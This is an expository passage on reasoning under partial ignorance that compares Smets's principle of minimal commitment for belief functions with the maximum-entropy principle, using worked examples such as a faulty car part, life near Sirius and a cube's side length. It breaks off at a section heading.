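# Minimal commitment and maximum entropy as rules for choosing beliefs under partial ignorance

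## Two rules for completing incomplete beliefs

The principle of minimal commitment and the maximum-entropy principle are rules for completing a set of beliefs when the evidence settles only some of them. Minimal commitment belongs to the theory of belief functions, a way of measuring belief that grew out of Arthur Dempster's statistical work in the 1960s and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. Maximum entropy belongs to probability theory, and physicists, engineers and statisticians have used it since the late 1950s. A person who follows either rule tries to believe no more than the evidence supports, but the rules use different measures of caution and can give different answers to the same problem.

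Suppose a car will not start, and exactly one of three parts is at fault: the alternator (a), the battery (b) or a cable (c). The owner knows nothing about cars and would adopt a mechanic's beliefs, but has heard only two of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mechanic believes to degree 0.3 that the fault is in the alternator, and to degree 0.5 that it is in the battery or the cable. These two values don't determine how to divide the 0.5 between the battery and the cable, or where to assign the remaining 0.2. *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) uses the same numbers, with letters in place of car parts.

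Minimal commitment leaves 0.3 on the alternator and 0.5 on the pair, without splitting the 0.5 between the pair's two parts. It assigns the missing 0.2 to all three parts jointly, so that 0.2 supports only the belief that one of them is at fault. Maximum entropy gives each part a probability of 1/3, provided the owner treats the mechanic's two numbers as minimum probabilities. This is the most even distribution over three parts, and it meets both minimums because 1/3 is at least 0.3 and 2/3 is at least 0.5.

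### Support for sets

The *frame* is the list {a, b, c} of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Smets writes it as Ω. A *mass*, m(A), is the part of someone's belief that supports the set A and nothing narrower. Masses are never negative, and they add up to 1. A mass of 0.5 can be assigned to {b, c} without being divided between b and c. A probability distribution is the special case in which all the mass is assigned to single possibilities.

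Two totals follow from the masses. The *belief function* gives the total support for a set, bel(A), which is the sum of the masses of all its non-empty subsets. The *plausibility* of a set, pl(A), is the most support it could still receive, and is the sum of the masses of all sets that overlap it:

$$\mathrm{bel}(A)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq B\subseteq A} m(B),\qquad \mathrm{pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B)$$

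For the car, the minimal-commitment answer comes out like this:

| Set | m | bel | pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| {b} | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| {c} | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| {a, b} | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| {b, c} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The battery's row looks odd to anyone used to probabilities. No part of the belief supports the battery in particular, so bel({b}) is 0, yet a mass of 0.7 could come to support it if later tests ruled out other possibilities. Smets also allows mass on the empty set to measure how much the sources of evidence contradict one another, but that mass is zero in this example.

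The *vacuous belief function*, at the far end, represents total ignorance. All its mass is on the whole frame, so every smaller set has belief 0 and every non-empty set has plausibility 1.

One belief function is *less committed* than another if its plausibility is at least as high for every set and higher for some. Suppose the owner moved the whole 0.5 onto the battery. The mechanic's two numbers, bel({a}) = 0.3 and bel({b, c}) = 0.5, would still hold. But the plausibility of the cable would drop from 0.7 to 0.2, that of {a, c} would drop from 1 to 0.5, and no plausibility would rise, so the owner would be more committed without having learned anything.

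Under the *principle of minimal commitment*, or least commitment principle, as Smets states it, one should choose the least committed of all the belief functions that the evidence justifies equally well. Someone with no evidence should therefore hold the vacuous function, which is the least committed of all.

It takes three steps to see that the table gives the least committed answer to the car problem. The 0.3 has to sit on {a} itself, because {a} has no smaller non-empty subset. The 0.5 has to sit somewhere inside {b, c}, and the widest place there is {b, c}. The last 0.2 cannot sit inside either of those sets, or the mechanic's numbers would come out higher than the ones the owner heard, and the widest place left is the whole frame. A wide set overlaps everything that a narrower set inside it overlaps, so these choices make every plausibility as high as it can be. (Not every problem has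 a single least committed answer, which is why Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, adds "if such a belief function exists" to the statement of the principle.)

### Evenness as a number

Maximum entropy instead chooses from the *credal set*, the set of all probability distributions that fit the evidence. For a belief function with no mass on the empty set, it contains every distribution P for which P(A) lies between bel(A) and pl(A) for every set A. In the car problem, the alternator's probability can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and the battery and the cable can share the rest in any proportion. For example, one distribution in the set assigns 0.3 to the alternator, 0.7 to the battery and 0 to the cable.

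*Entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of information, is a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

$$H(P)=-\sum_{i} p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A distribution that makes one part certain has entropy 0. The lopsided distribution above, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Giving the alternator 0.5 and the other two parts 0.25 each yields 1.5 bits, and the uniform distribution yields log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits.

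Nothing can beat the uniform distribution, and the proof is short. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Take n possibilities, put x = 1/(n pᵢ) for each one whose probability is not zero, multiply by pᵢ and add up:

$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{1}{n p_i}\;\le\;\sum_i\left(\frac1n-p_i\right)\;\le\;0$$

In natural logarithms, the left-hand side is H(P) − ln n. Entropy therefore never exceeds ln n, and it equals ln n only when every pᵢ is 1/n.

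The *maximum-entropy principle* is to choose, from the probability distributions that fit the evidence, the one with the highest entropy. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed it in 1957, writing that one must use "that probability distribution which has maximum entropy subject to whatever is known" (quoted in Williamson 2023, *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*). In Williamson's example, there are four possible outcomes, and we know only that the first has a chance of 0.1. Under the principle, the other three share the remaining 0.9 equally, so each gets 0.3.

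When the credal set is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, at most one distribution in it has maximum entropy. Entropy is strictly concave, so if two different distributions tied for the maximum, their average would have higher entropy than either. That average would also fit the evidence, so neither distribution could have been the maximum.

The proviso about minimum probabilities matters here because Smets did not accept that a degree of belief is a lower limit on some unknown probability. In his theory, the mechanic's 0.3 is the strength of the mechanic's support for the alternator, with no hidden probability behind it. One can always work out which distributions lie between bel and pl, but for Smets they are a by-product of the belief function and do not explain what it means. The answer of 1/3 for each part therefore solves a version of the problem translated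 into constraints on probabilities. Some translation is unavoidable because the maximum-entropy principle applies only to such constraints.

### Where the rules came from

Jaynes already thought of his rule in terms of commitment, defending the maximum-entropy distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". He used it to rebuild statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of gases and other bulk matter from that of their particles, as a form of inference.

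The counterpart for belief functions came almost thirty years later. *The Dynamic of Belief in the transferable belief model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices* (Klawonn and Smets, 2013; first appeared in 1992) traces the ordering by commitment to two works from 1986. *The entailment principle for dempster—shafer granules* (Yager, 1986) extends a rule of inference from the theory of approximate reasoning to belief functions. *A Set-Theoretic View of Belief Functions*, by Dubois and Prade, treats a belief function as a kind of generalised set and compares four definitions of what it means for one to be contained in another.

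In *Partially Specified Belief Functions*, a paper from 1993, Moral and de Campos (2013) credit Yen-Teh Hsia with the idea of using an order on belief functions to complete a partial opinion. Hsia's main publication on it is *Characterizing Belief with Minimum Commitment* (Hsia, 1991). They add that Hsia did not work out how to calculate the resulting belief function. Smets made the principle of minimal commitment central to his own theory, the transferable belief model, because he held that a degree of belief should be a degree of *justified* support.

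Smets described the relation between the two rules in two ways. In *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (Smets 2013, written in 1999), he made the stronger claim that minimal commitment "replaces the maximum entropy principle used in probability theory". He also said, more mildly, that minimal commitment is in spirit "not far from what the probabilists try to achieve" with maximum entropy. The milder remark appears both before and after the stronger one, in the 1992 paper with Klawonn and in the survey of 2000, so he doesn't seem to have changed his mind. The two remarks are compatible if "replaces" refers to the rule's role within a theory of belief functions and "not far from" refers to its motive. Neither remark implies that the two rules give the same numbers, and in the car example they don't.

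### An ordering against a score

Denœux (2021), in the draft textbook *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, presents the two rules as versions of one principle, which is to choose the most uncertain option consistent with the evidence. In Denœux's account, one belief function is less committed than another exactly when its credal set strictly contains the other's. Minimal commitment therefore keeps as many distributions as the evidence allows, whereas maximum entropy picks one.

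The two rules differ more deeply in how they compare candidates. Entropy is a single number, so for any two distributions, either one scores higher or they tie. Commitment gives only a partial order, in which some pairs of belief functions have no ranking. In the car example, if the owner moved the spare 0.2 from the whole frame to {a, b}, the cable's plausibility would fall to 0.5 and the battery's would stay at 0.7. Moving the 0.2 to {a, c} instead would reverse the two figures. Both results are more committed than the table's answer, but neither is less committed than the other, because each has the higher plausibility for one of the parts.

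When a partial order ranks two belief functions, the ranking is hard to dispute because the preferred one leaves at least as much open on every set. A score can rank any two belief functions, but whoever uses it has to argue that it is the right score.

Dubois and Prade proposed minimum specificity, a rule that scores belief functions and that Moral and de Campos describe as intuitively similar to maximum entropy. The usual score is the sum of each mass divided by the size of its set, and the rule selects the belief function with the lowest score. The answer in the table scores 0.3 + 0.5/2 + 0.2/3, or about 0.617, and each of the two rivals in the last example scores 0.65. Moral and de Campos point out that whenever a least committed belief function exists, minimum specificity selects it.

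The difficulty is agreeing on which measure of entropy to maximize. Denœux thinks the case for Shannon's entropy is strong for probabilities, but finds the situation for belief functions much less clear. Putting the masses into Shannon's formula in place of the probabilities doesn't work, because the vacuous belief function, which represents total ignorance, has a single mass of 1 and so gets an entropy of 0. A belief function representing certainty that the battery was dead would get the same entropy.

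Another candidate, *nonspecificity*, weights each mass by the logarithm of the size of its set. It handles the vacuous function properly, but it gives 0 to every probability distribution, whether even or lopsided. A third is the highest entropy of any distribution in the credal set. For the car this is 1.585 bits, because the set includes the uniform distribution, but an owner who had never spoken to the mechanic would also get 1.585 bits. Each of these measures captures some aspect of uncertainty and misses another, which is a fair reason to prefer an ordering that needs none of them.

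### Holding a belief and betting on it

The table gives the battery a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.7, which doesn't help an owner with money for only one spare part decide which to buy. Smets addresses this problem in the *transferable belief model* by separating two levels. At the credal level (from the Latin *credo*, "I believe"), people represent their beliefs as belief functions. At the pignistic level (from *pignus*, a bet), they turn the belief function into probabilities to make decisions.

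The split is a reply to a standard argument for probability, that a person must use a probability distribution to bet coherently. Smets accepts this for decisions, but denies that it settles how anyone should hold beliefs when they have no decision to make.

The *pignistic probability*, BetP, comes from dividing each mass equally among the members of its set. For a single possibility x, with |A| for the number of members of A,

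$$\mathrm{BetP}(x)=\sum_{A\ni x}\frac{m(A)}{|A|\,\bigl(1-m(\emptyset)\bigr)}$$

The factor 1 − m(∅) rescales the result when there is mass on the empty set, and here it equals 1. Smets derives the formula from conditions on rational betting, which come up later with an urn of unknown composition. For the car, the alternator gets its own 0.3 and a third of the 0.2, about 0.367. The battery and the cable each get half of the 0.5 and a third of the 0.2, about 0.317. The alternator is therefore a slightly better bet than either of the other parts under Smets's rule, whereas maximum entropy makes all three equally likely.

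Both calculations use equal division, but their results differ because they treat the mechanic's 0.3 differently. Under the maximum-entropy reading, 0.3 is only a lower bound on the alternator's probability, and it has no effect because the uniform distribution already satisfies it. The pignistic calculation assigns the full 0.3 to the alternator and then adds the alternator's share of the 0.2.

The two rules agree when no mass is left unassigned. In Williamson's example with four outcomes, a mass of 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the other three together gives pignistic probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the same as maximum entropy.

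## Total ignorance and the choice of how to list the possibilities

With no evidence, maximum entropy spreads probability evenly over the frame (the list of possibilities), while minimal commitment assigns all the belief mass to the frame as a whole. The probability that maximum entropy gives each possibility therefore depends on how many the frame contains, which is up to whoever writes the list.

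In his 1976 book, Glenn Shafer uses the example of whether there is life near the star Sirius, which Cuzzolin works through in *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018). Scientists with no evidence either way begin with two possibilities, life and no life, and maximum entropy gives life a probability of 1/2. Then they notice that "no life" could mean either planets without life or no planets at all. With three possibilities on the list, maximum entropy gives life a probability of 1/3, even though the scientists have learned nothing new about Sirius.

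Splitting the other answer pushes the number up. Dubois, in *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, asks about life beyond Earth and divides "life" into animal life and plant life only, which makes the probability of life 2/3. The vacuous belief function gives the same answer for all three lists:

| Possibilities listed | P(life) under maximum entropy | bel(life) | pl(life) |
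|---|---|---|---|
| life; no life | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| life; planets without life; no planets | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| animal life; plant life only; no life | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

The formula for entropy explains the shift. Let p be the probability of life, and divide the rest equally between the two lifeless cases. The entropy in bits is then

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)+(1-p)$$

The first two terms are the entropy of the original yes-or-no question, and their sum peaks at p = 1/2. The last term is the extra uncertainty about which lifeless case holds. It grows as life becomes less probable, so the maximum of the whole expression is below p = 1/2. Setting the slope to zero gives (1 − p)/p = 2, or p = 1/3. With j kinds of life and k kinds of lifelessness, the maximum is at p = j/(j + k), so a suitable list can produce any fraction between 0 and 1.

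Belief functions avoid this because a mass can stay on a set when someone divides that set more finely. In Smets's example, a machine has failed because of one faulty circuit. The circuits come from two factories, and the owner has some reason to suspect the second, which we can suppose gives it a mass of 0.6. The owner then learns that the first factory paints its circuits green and the second paints them white or pink. Colour has nothing to do with failure, so the 0.6 moves undivided to {white, pink}, and the belief in green equals the earlier belief in the first factory.

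People can also change the list without meaning to, by choosing different words. Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, supposes that all we know is that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9. Maximum entropy then gives life a probability of 0.5. If the vocabulary has "plant life" and "animal life" in place of "life", there are four combinations, three of which include life, so the probability of life becomes 0.75.

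### A race and a cube

Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (the paper dates from the 1980s), give the example of a horse race. In it, a bettor knows nothing about whether "number 4 will win" or "an even number will win", and expresses this ignorance by giving each proposition probability 1/2. But a win for number 4 is also a win for an even number, so the other even numbers are left with probability 0. The bettor has ruled out horses 2, 6 and 8 without knowing anything about them. The vacuous belief function instead gives both propositions belief 0, and a win for some other even number still has plausibility 1.

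If we count the horses first, maximum entropy gives consistent probabilities. With eight runners, number 4 gets 1/8 and the even numbers get 1/2 in total. Dubois and Prade accept this for dice and other games of chance, but they object that an expert building a knowledge base (the facts and rules a reasoning program uses) often doesn't know how many horses there are. The expert can add an entry for "all other possibilities", but an even spread is then hard to defend. Five known horses and "any other horse" would each get 1/6, whether there was one other horse or fifteen. A belief function also needs a complete list, but the list can be coarse. "Number 4", "another even number" and "an odd number" cover a race of any size.

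They also object that maximum entropy doesn't distinguish ignorance from randomness, even when the list is complete. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin that nobody has ever tossed and for one that has landed heads in half of its million tosses, although we know about as much as anyone could about the second coin. A belief function can distinguish the two by putting all the mass on {heads, tails} for the untossed coin and 0.5 on each side for the other. The distinction matters in practice because more evidence can reduce ignorance but does little about randomness.

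A continuous quantity has no finite list of possibilities to count. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 0 and 1 metre. If we spread probability evenly over the side length, the chance that the side is under 0.5 metres is 0.5. But the volume is also between 0 and 1 cubic metre, and the side is under 0.5 metres exactly when the volume is under 0.5³ = 0.125 cubic metres. Spreading probability evenly over volume therefore gives a chance of 0.125, and spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 0.25.

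Seidenfeld called this an old problem in *Statistical evidence and belief functions* (1978), and it is still part of the standard case against using uniform distributions to model ignorance. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, teaches it with a quantity X and its reciprocal 1/X, alongside the problem of splitting a possibility. The vacuous belief function avoids this problem because it puts all its mass on the full range of cubes, which is the same set however we measure them, so "side under half a metre" has belief 0 and plausibility 1 on every scale.

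### Three labelled papers

Besides the examples above, Smets has a general argument for the vacuous function. In it, someone has written one proposition on each of three pieces of paper, labelled A, B and C. You know that exactly one of the propositions is true, but you have no idea what they are.

By symmetry, you should believe each one to the same degree, α. Smets adds that you have no reason to believe C any more or less than "A or B", so bel({A, B}) is also α. Belief in a pair is never less than the sum of the beliefs in its two members, because the pair's belief includes both their masses. So α ≥ 2α, and α must be 0. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so all the mass is on {A, B, C}. No probability distribution can meet both conditions. The probability of "A or B" would be 2α, which equals α only if α is 0, but three probabilities of 0 don't add up to 1.

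The argument depends on the step from C to "A or B". A defender of maximum entropy can say that you have a reason to favour "A or B", because it is true in two of the three cases. Smets's symmetry applies to any propositions, however many labels they cover. The Sirius example gives some support for this. If paper A reads "planets without life", B "no planets" and C "life", then "A or B" means "no life", and the scientists began by treating "life" and "no life" alike. Still, someone who thinks the number of cases matters will reject the premise, and the argument gives them no independent reason to accept it.

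Other writers build the premise into their definition of ignorance. For Dubois, to be ignorant is to have the same belief in every event that is neither certain nor impossible. With three possibilities there are six such events, and no probability distribution can give all six the same value. Giang's *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) likewise finds that no single probability function satisfies its definition of vacuous belief, although the set of all probability functions does. Someone who wants to represent ignorance stably can therefore stay within probability theory by keeping the whole set instead of picking one member.

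### Replies for maximum entropy

One reply is that the choice of list is information. Jaeger recounts that Jeff Paris formulated a principle called atomicity, under which replacing a proposition such as "life" with a compound such as "plant life or animal life" should not change the inferred probabilities. Paris proved that no rule that always selects a single distribution can satisfy it. He and Alena Vencovská later argued that atomicity was unreasonable, because someone's choice between the simple and the compound description is relevant evidence.

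Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, prove that any method of probabilistic inference that is independent of representation and ignores irrelevant information is essentially logical entailment, yielding only what already follows from the premises. Such a method cannot even assume by default that two unrelated propositions are independent. So maximum entropy isn't unusual in depending on how the possibilities are listed, and any rule that goes beyond the evidence is likely to do the same. The vacuous belief function stays the same however the possibilities are listed for a related reason, which is that it never goes beyond the evidence. The scientists learn nothing new about Sirius from a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

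The list of possibilities is clearly information in the case of a die, since we list six faces because the object has six similar sides. But in the Sirius example, the longer list comes from thinking a little harder about what "no life" means, and it's difficult to see why that should count as evidence against life. Halpern and Koller suggest a compromise that demands the same answer only under a certain class of changes in language, though someone still has to choose the class. It might allow "colourful" to become "red or blue or green" but not allow "red" to become "sparrow".

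A more technical reply is to measure evenness against a *reference measure*, a set of weights M(x) that states how much each possibility counts for before any evidence comes in. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, first published in 2000, writes the entropy as

$$H_M(P)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{M(x)}{P(x)}$$

With equal weights of 1, this is ordinary entropy. With no evidence, it is highest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. If the scientists give "life" a weight of 1 and "no life" a weight of 2, life gets probability 1/3 on the short list. It also gets 1/3 on the long list if each possibility there has a weight of 1. Grünwald shows that whenever the weights on the two lists are compatible, maximum entropy gives the same answer to every question that both lists can express.

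The same repair works for the cube. If the reference measure is even in the side s, it has density (1/3)v^(−2/3) in the volume v, and volumes below 1/8 get a probability of 1/2, the same as sides below 1/2. This removes the contradiction, but somebody now has to justify the weights. Symmetry or physics may supply them, as with the die, but the cube example gives no reason to start from side rather than volume.

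Grünwald asks what the distribution is for. Imagine a lottery in which every ticket costs the same and a winning ticket pays b times its price. If the tickets are "life" and "no life", a gambler who divides a sum of money equally between them is certain to end up with b/2 times that sum. With three tickets, an equal division guarantees b/3 times the sum. No other division guarantees as much. The maximum-entropy distribution is a safe way to place stakes in this sense, which comes up again when a chance is known only to lie within a range. On this reading, 1/2 and 1/3 are the stakes on life in two different lotteries, so they need not agree. Grünwald suggests treating the distribution as "wrong yet useful", a reasonable guide to some predictions and a poor guide to others.

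This leads to a rule about which list to use. Evidence often comes as the average of some quantity, and that quantity is the "glasses" of Grünwald's title. When no reference measure is available, he proposes giving equal weight to each value the quantity can take, and then answering only questions that its value would settle. Suppose we know the average size class of a group of planets, on a scale of 1, 2 and 3. If we give the three classes equal weight, the probability that a planet is in class 3 is the same however finely anyone subdivides the classes. But the size class doesn't settle whether the planet has rings. For questions like that, Grünwald thinks any specific guess is basically arbitrary and that one should not use maximum entropy.

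Applying that to Sirius gives a rather awkward result for maximum entropy. The scientists have measured nothing, so there is no quantity whose value would settle whether there is life. Unless background knowledge supplies a reference measure, they should decline to give a probability. Grünwald's defence of the maximum-entropy principle is good for partial evidence, but it does not extend to total ignorance.

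### The problem returns with bets

Smets's theory needs a pignistic probability for every decision, so he cannot decline to give one. Dividing the vacuous belief function's mass equally gives life a probability of 1/2 on the short Sirius list and 1/3 on the long one, the same numbers that belief functions were supposed to avoid.

Smets addresses this with the example of a guard in a power plant. Two alarms that the guard has never heard of are on. The guard reads in the manual that one means circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the other means circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing else about either circuit, so the pignistic probability of C1 is 1/2 and that of D1 is 1/3. The guard then reads on the next page that C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1. A guard who held the two probabilities as beliefs would now have to change at least one, with no basis for choosing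 which.

Smets's requirement that equivalent propositions have equal beliefs changes neither, because C1 and D1 both have belief 0 and so already satisfy it. Betting probabilities also depend on the *betting frame*, the list of possibilities on which a person can place separate stakes. A bet on circuit C has two such possibilities, and a bet on circuit D has three.

An opponent could exploit the guard in this way only if the guard trades under the two-way frame first and the three-way frame later. The opponent would sell the guard a ticket on C1 for 1/2, then buy one on D1 from the guard for 1/3. The tickets pay out together, so the guard would lose 1/6 of the prize for certain. If both tickets are on offer at once and the guard can stake separately on D1, D2 and D3, there is a single betting frame with three members, and C1 is worth 1/3 as well. Smets's definition doesn't obviously rule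 out changing frames between trades.

Smets cites Nic Wilson's result that the pignistic probabilities from all possible betting frames make up the whole credal set. For the vacuous function, that set contains every distribution, so the choice of betting frame can give the odds on life almost any value, just as the choice of list can under maximum entropy.

Smets and Grünwald are close on betting, since both tie the probabilities to the bets on offer. But Smets's guard also has a state of belief that stays the same when the bets change. A belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 in every state of the circuit would give the guard good reason to phone an engineer before betting. Odds of 1/2 alone would not show this ignorance, because they would be the same if the guard had years of records showing that C1 and C2 were equally common.

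## An opinion reported only in part

Minimal commitment could be applied to the mechanic's two reports as they stood, but maximum entropy required reinterpreting them first. Exact probabilities for the alternator and for "battery or cable" would have to add up to 1, but 0.3 and 0.5 add up to 0.8, so no distribution fits them. Reading them as lower bounds removes the contradiction but gives the owner less information.

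Suppose the mechanic's belief in the pair stays at 0.5 and the belief in the alternator is x. Minimal commitment assigns x to the alternator, 0.5 to the pair and the remaining 0.5 − x to the whole frame. The pignistic probability of the alternator is then x + (0.5 − x)/3. Maximum entropy gives the alternator 1/3, or x if x is larger.

| Reported belief in the alternator | Pignistic probability | Maximum entropy |
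|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| 0.4 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The pignistic figure changes whenever the mechanic's opinion changes, while the maximum-entropy figure is the same for any x from 0 to 1/3. Maximum entropy therefore gives the owner the same figure whether the mechanic reports a weak suspicion or has none at all. A defender of maximum entropy can correctly reply that "at least 0.1" is no evidence against 1/3, but the owner's figure still doesn't reflect the suspicion the mechanic was reporting.

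### Overlapping reports

The car is an easy case because the two reported sets don't overlap. Moral and de Campos study harder cases. Suppose the mechanic reports a belief of 0.6 in "alternator or battery" and 0.7 in "battery or cable". These add up to 1.3, but there is only 1 unit of mass, so at least 0.3 must count towards both reports. The only non-empty set inside both pairs is the battery alone, so the battery gets at least 0.3. Minimal commitment assigns exactly 0.3 to the battery, 0.3 to the first pair and 0.4 to the second, which leaves nothing for the whole frame.

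This is the one least committed answer. The plausibility of a set is 1 minus the belief in everything outside it, so the reports fix the alternator's plausibility at 0.3 and the cable's at 0.4. "Alternator or cable" has a plausibility of at most 0.7, because the belief in the battery alone is at least 0.3. Every other non-empty set already has a plausibility of 1.

The two rules now lead to quite different advice for the owner. The pignistic probabilities are 0.15 for the alternator, 0.65 for the battery and 0.2 for the cable. Maximum entropy would otherwise give each part 1/3, but "battery or cable" needs at least 0.7, so it gives the alternator 0.3 and the other two 0.35 each. An owner who uses the pignistic probabilities can buy a battery with some confidence, but one who uses maximum entropy has no reason to choose the battery over the cable.

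Now suppose the mechanic reports 0.5 for each of the three pairs. Let s be the total mass on single parts, t the total on pairs and w the mass on the whole frame. Each single part belongs to two pairs, so adding the three reports gives 2s + t = 1.5. The masses sum to 1, so s + t + w = 1. Subtracting this from the first equation gives s = 0.5 + w, so the total mass on single parts must be at least 0.5.

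The reports don't determine how the 0.5 is divided among the single parts. The battery could take all of it, with the other 0.5 on "alternator or cable", and either of the other parts could take the battery's place. The plausibility of a pair is 1 minus the mass on the part it leaves out, so any one pair can have plausibility 1, and so can two pairs at once. A least committed belief function would have to give all three pairs plausibility 1, which would leave no mass on any single part. Since the reports require 0.5 on single parts, no least committed belief function exists.

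### Breaking the tie with a score

Minimum specificity, Dubois and Prade's rule, can still give an answer here because it compares candidates by a number. If the mechanic has reported beliefs a₁, a₂ and so on in sets A₁, A₂ and so on, the rule is a linear programme, a problem of minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints:

$$\min_m \sum_{A\neq\emptyset}\frac{m(A)}{|A|}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\emptyset\neq B\subseteq A_i} m(B)=a_i,\quad \sum_{A\neq\emptyset} m(A)=1,\quad m(A)\ge 0$$

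For the three pairs the score is s + t/2 + w/3, which the two equations above reduce to 0.75 + w/3. The minimum is at w = 0, and it doesn't matter how the single parts divide their 0.5. Three solutions sit at the corners of the tied set:

| Solution | Mass of 0.5 on | Other 0.5 on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | battery | alternator or cable |
| 2 | alternator | battery or cable |
| 3 | cable | alternator or battery |

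Moral and de Campos propose averaging the corners, which they call the symmetry principle. This puts 1/6 on each single part and on each pair. That seems fair, since the parts are interchangeable in the mechanic's report. The resulting pignistic probabilities are 1/3 each, the same as under maximum entropy.

A problem arises when someone points out that the car has two cables, a positive and a negative one. Solution 3 now has 0.5 on the two cables and 0.5 on "alternator or battery", for a score of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Solution 1 has 0.5 on the battery alone and 0.5 on a set of three, for a score of about 0.667, and solution 2 has the same score. Solution 3 therefore wins outright, and the pignistic probability of a faulty cable rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although the mechanic has said nothing new. Maximum entropy makes the same jump, so the score reintroduces the Sirius problem. The split doesn't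 affect minimal commitment, but only because minimal commitment gives no answer before or after it.

Moral and de Campos also prove that a least committed answer exists whenever the reports are consistent and the overlap of any two reported sets is itself a reported set (counting the empty set and the whole frame as reported). A direct formula then gives the answer. The original car example meets this overlap condition, but the condition is not necessary, as the 0.6 and 0.7 case shows. They also make the linear programme smaller. A frame of 20 parts has over a million subsets, but only the reported sets, their overlaps and the whole frame can carry mass in the optimum. Three reports therefore leave at most eight sets to consider, however many parts the frame has.

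The practical remedy is to ask the mechanic about the overlaps. If the mechanic is unavailable, Moral and de Campos suggest using the mechanic's choice of sets as a clue. Their *focusing principle* is to keep the mass on the sets the mechanic mentioned wherever the numbers allow. Suppose there are five parts, and the mechanic reports 0.2 for each of "alternator or battery", "alternator or cable" and "alternator or starter". Minimum specificity puts 0.2 on the alternator alone and 0.8 on the frame, with a score of 0.36. The focusing principle puts 0.2 on each pair and 0.4 on the frame, with a score of 0.38. A mechanic who meant the first assignment would surely have just said "0.2 for the alternator". This is a good argument when the mechanic chose the sets, but Moral and de Campos accept that it fails when the questioner chose them.

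### Why maximum entropy has one answer

Maximum entropy has no such gaps as long as the credal set is non-empty, convex and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Entropy is continuous, so it has a maximum on the set, and the earlier averaging argument shows that only one distribution attains it. Consistent lower bounds on probabilities always produce a set of this kind.

Without both conditions, there may be no unique maximum. If we know only that a coin's chance of heads is strictly greater than 1/2, entropy keeps rising as the chance falls towards 1/2 and never reaches a maximum. If we know the chance is either 0.2 or 0.8, the set isn't convex and the two distributions have equal entropy.

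The averaging argument works because entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different tied solutions has higher entropy than either. The minimum-specificity score is linear, so a mixture of two tied solutions only ties with them. Maximizing a strictly concave score on belief functions would always give a single answer, but the choice of score would need justification.

### More than one way to be less committed

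So far "less committed" has meant having higher plausibilities, which is Smets's definition. Denœux (2010), in *Theory of belief functions*, sets it beside two others. One uses the *commonality* of a set, which is the sum of the masses of all the sets that contain it:

$$q(A)=\sum_{B\supseteq A} m(B)$$

One belief function is less committed than another in this sense if its commonalities are at least as high for every set and higher for some. Denœux gives commonality a practical interpretation, which Klawonn and Smets thought it lacked. If we learn that the truth is in A, the commonality q(A) is the mass that still supports A but nothing narrower, so it measures our remaining ignorance.

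The other ordering is *specialisation*. One belief function is a specialisation of another if we can get it by moving mass from sets to their own subsets, as when the owner shifted the 0.5 from "battery or cable" to the battery. This is the strictest of the three. A specialisation is always at least as committed by plausibility and by commonality, but neither of those implies specialisation, and neither implies the other. (Denœux also defines a fourth ordering, based on weights of evidence, which is stricter still.)

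Plausibility and commonality can even give opposite verdicts. Take one belief function with 1/3 on each pair of parts, and another with 1/6 on each single part and 1/2 on the whole frame:

| | pl of a single part | pl of a pair | q of a pair | q of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 on each pair | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/6 on each part, 1/2 on the frame | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first is less committed when measured by plausibility, and the second when measured by commonality. Anyone who says "believe no more than the evidence supports" still has to choose between them.

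The choice of ordering can also determine whether there is a unique least committed belief function. Suppose the mechanic reports only betting odds, with pignistic probabilities of 0.7 for the alternator, 0.2 for the battery and 0.1 for the cable. Infinitely many belief functions produce these odds. Denœux reports that exactly one of them is least committed when they are compared by commonality. It assigns a mass of 0.5 to the alternator, 0.2 to "alternator or battery" and 0.3 to the frame, which contains all three parts.

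No belief function with these odds is least committed when commitment is compared by plausibility. Masses of 0.4 on the alternator, 0.4 on "alternator or battery" and 0.2 on "alternator or cable" give the same odds, but they raise the plausibility of "battery or cable" from 0.5 to 0.6 and lower that of the cable from 0.3 to 0.2. No belief function with these odds can give 0.6 to "battery or cable" and 0.3 to the cable. A plausibility of 0.3 for the cable requires a mass of 0.3 on the whole frame, which limits the plausibility of "battery or cable" to 0.5.

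### Could one number do the job?

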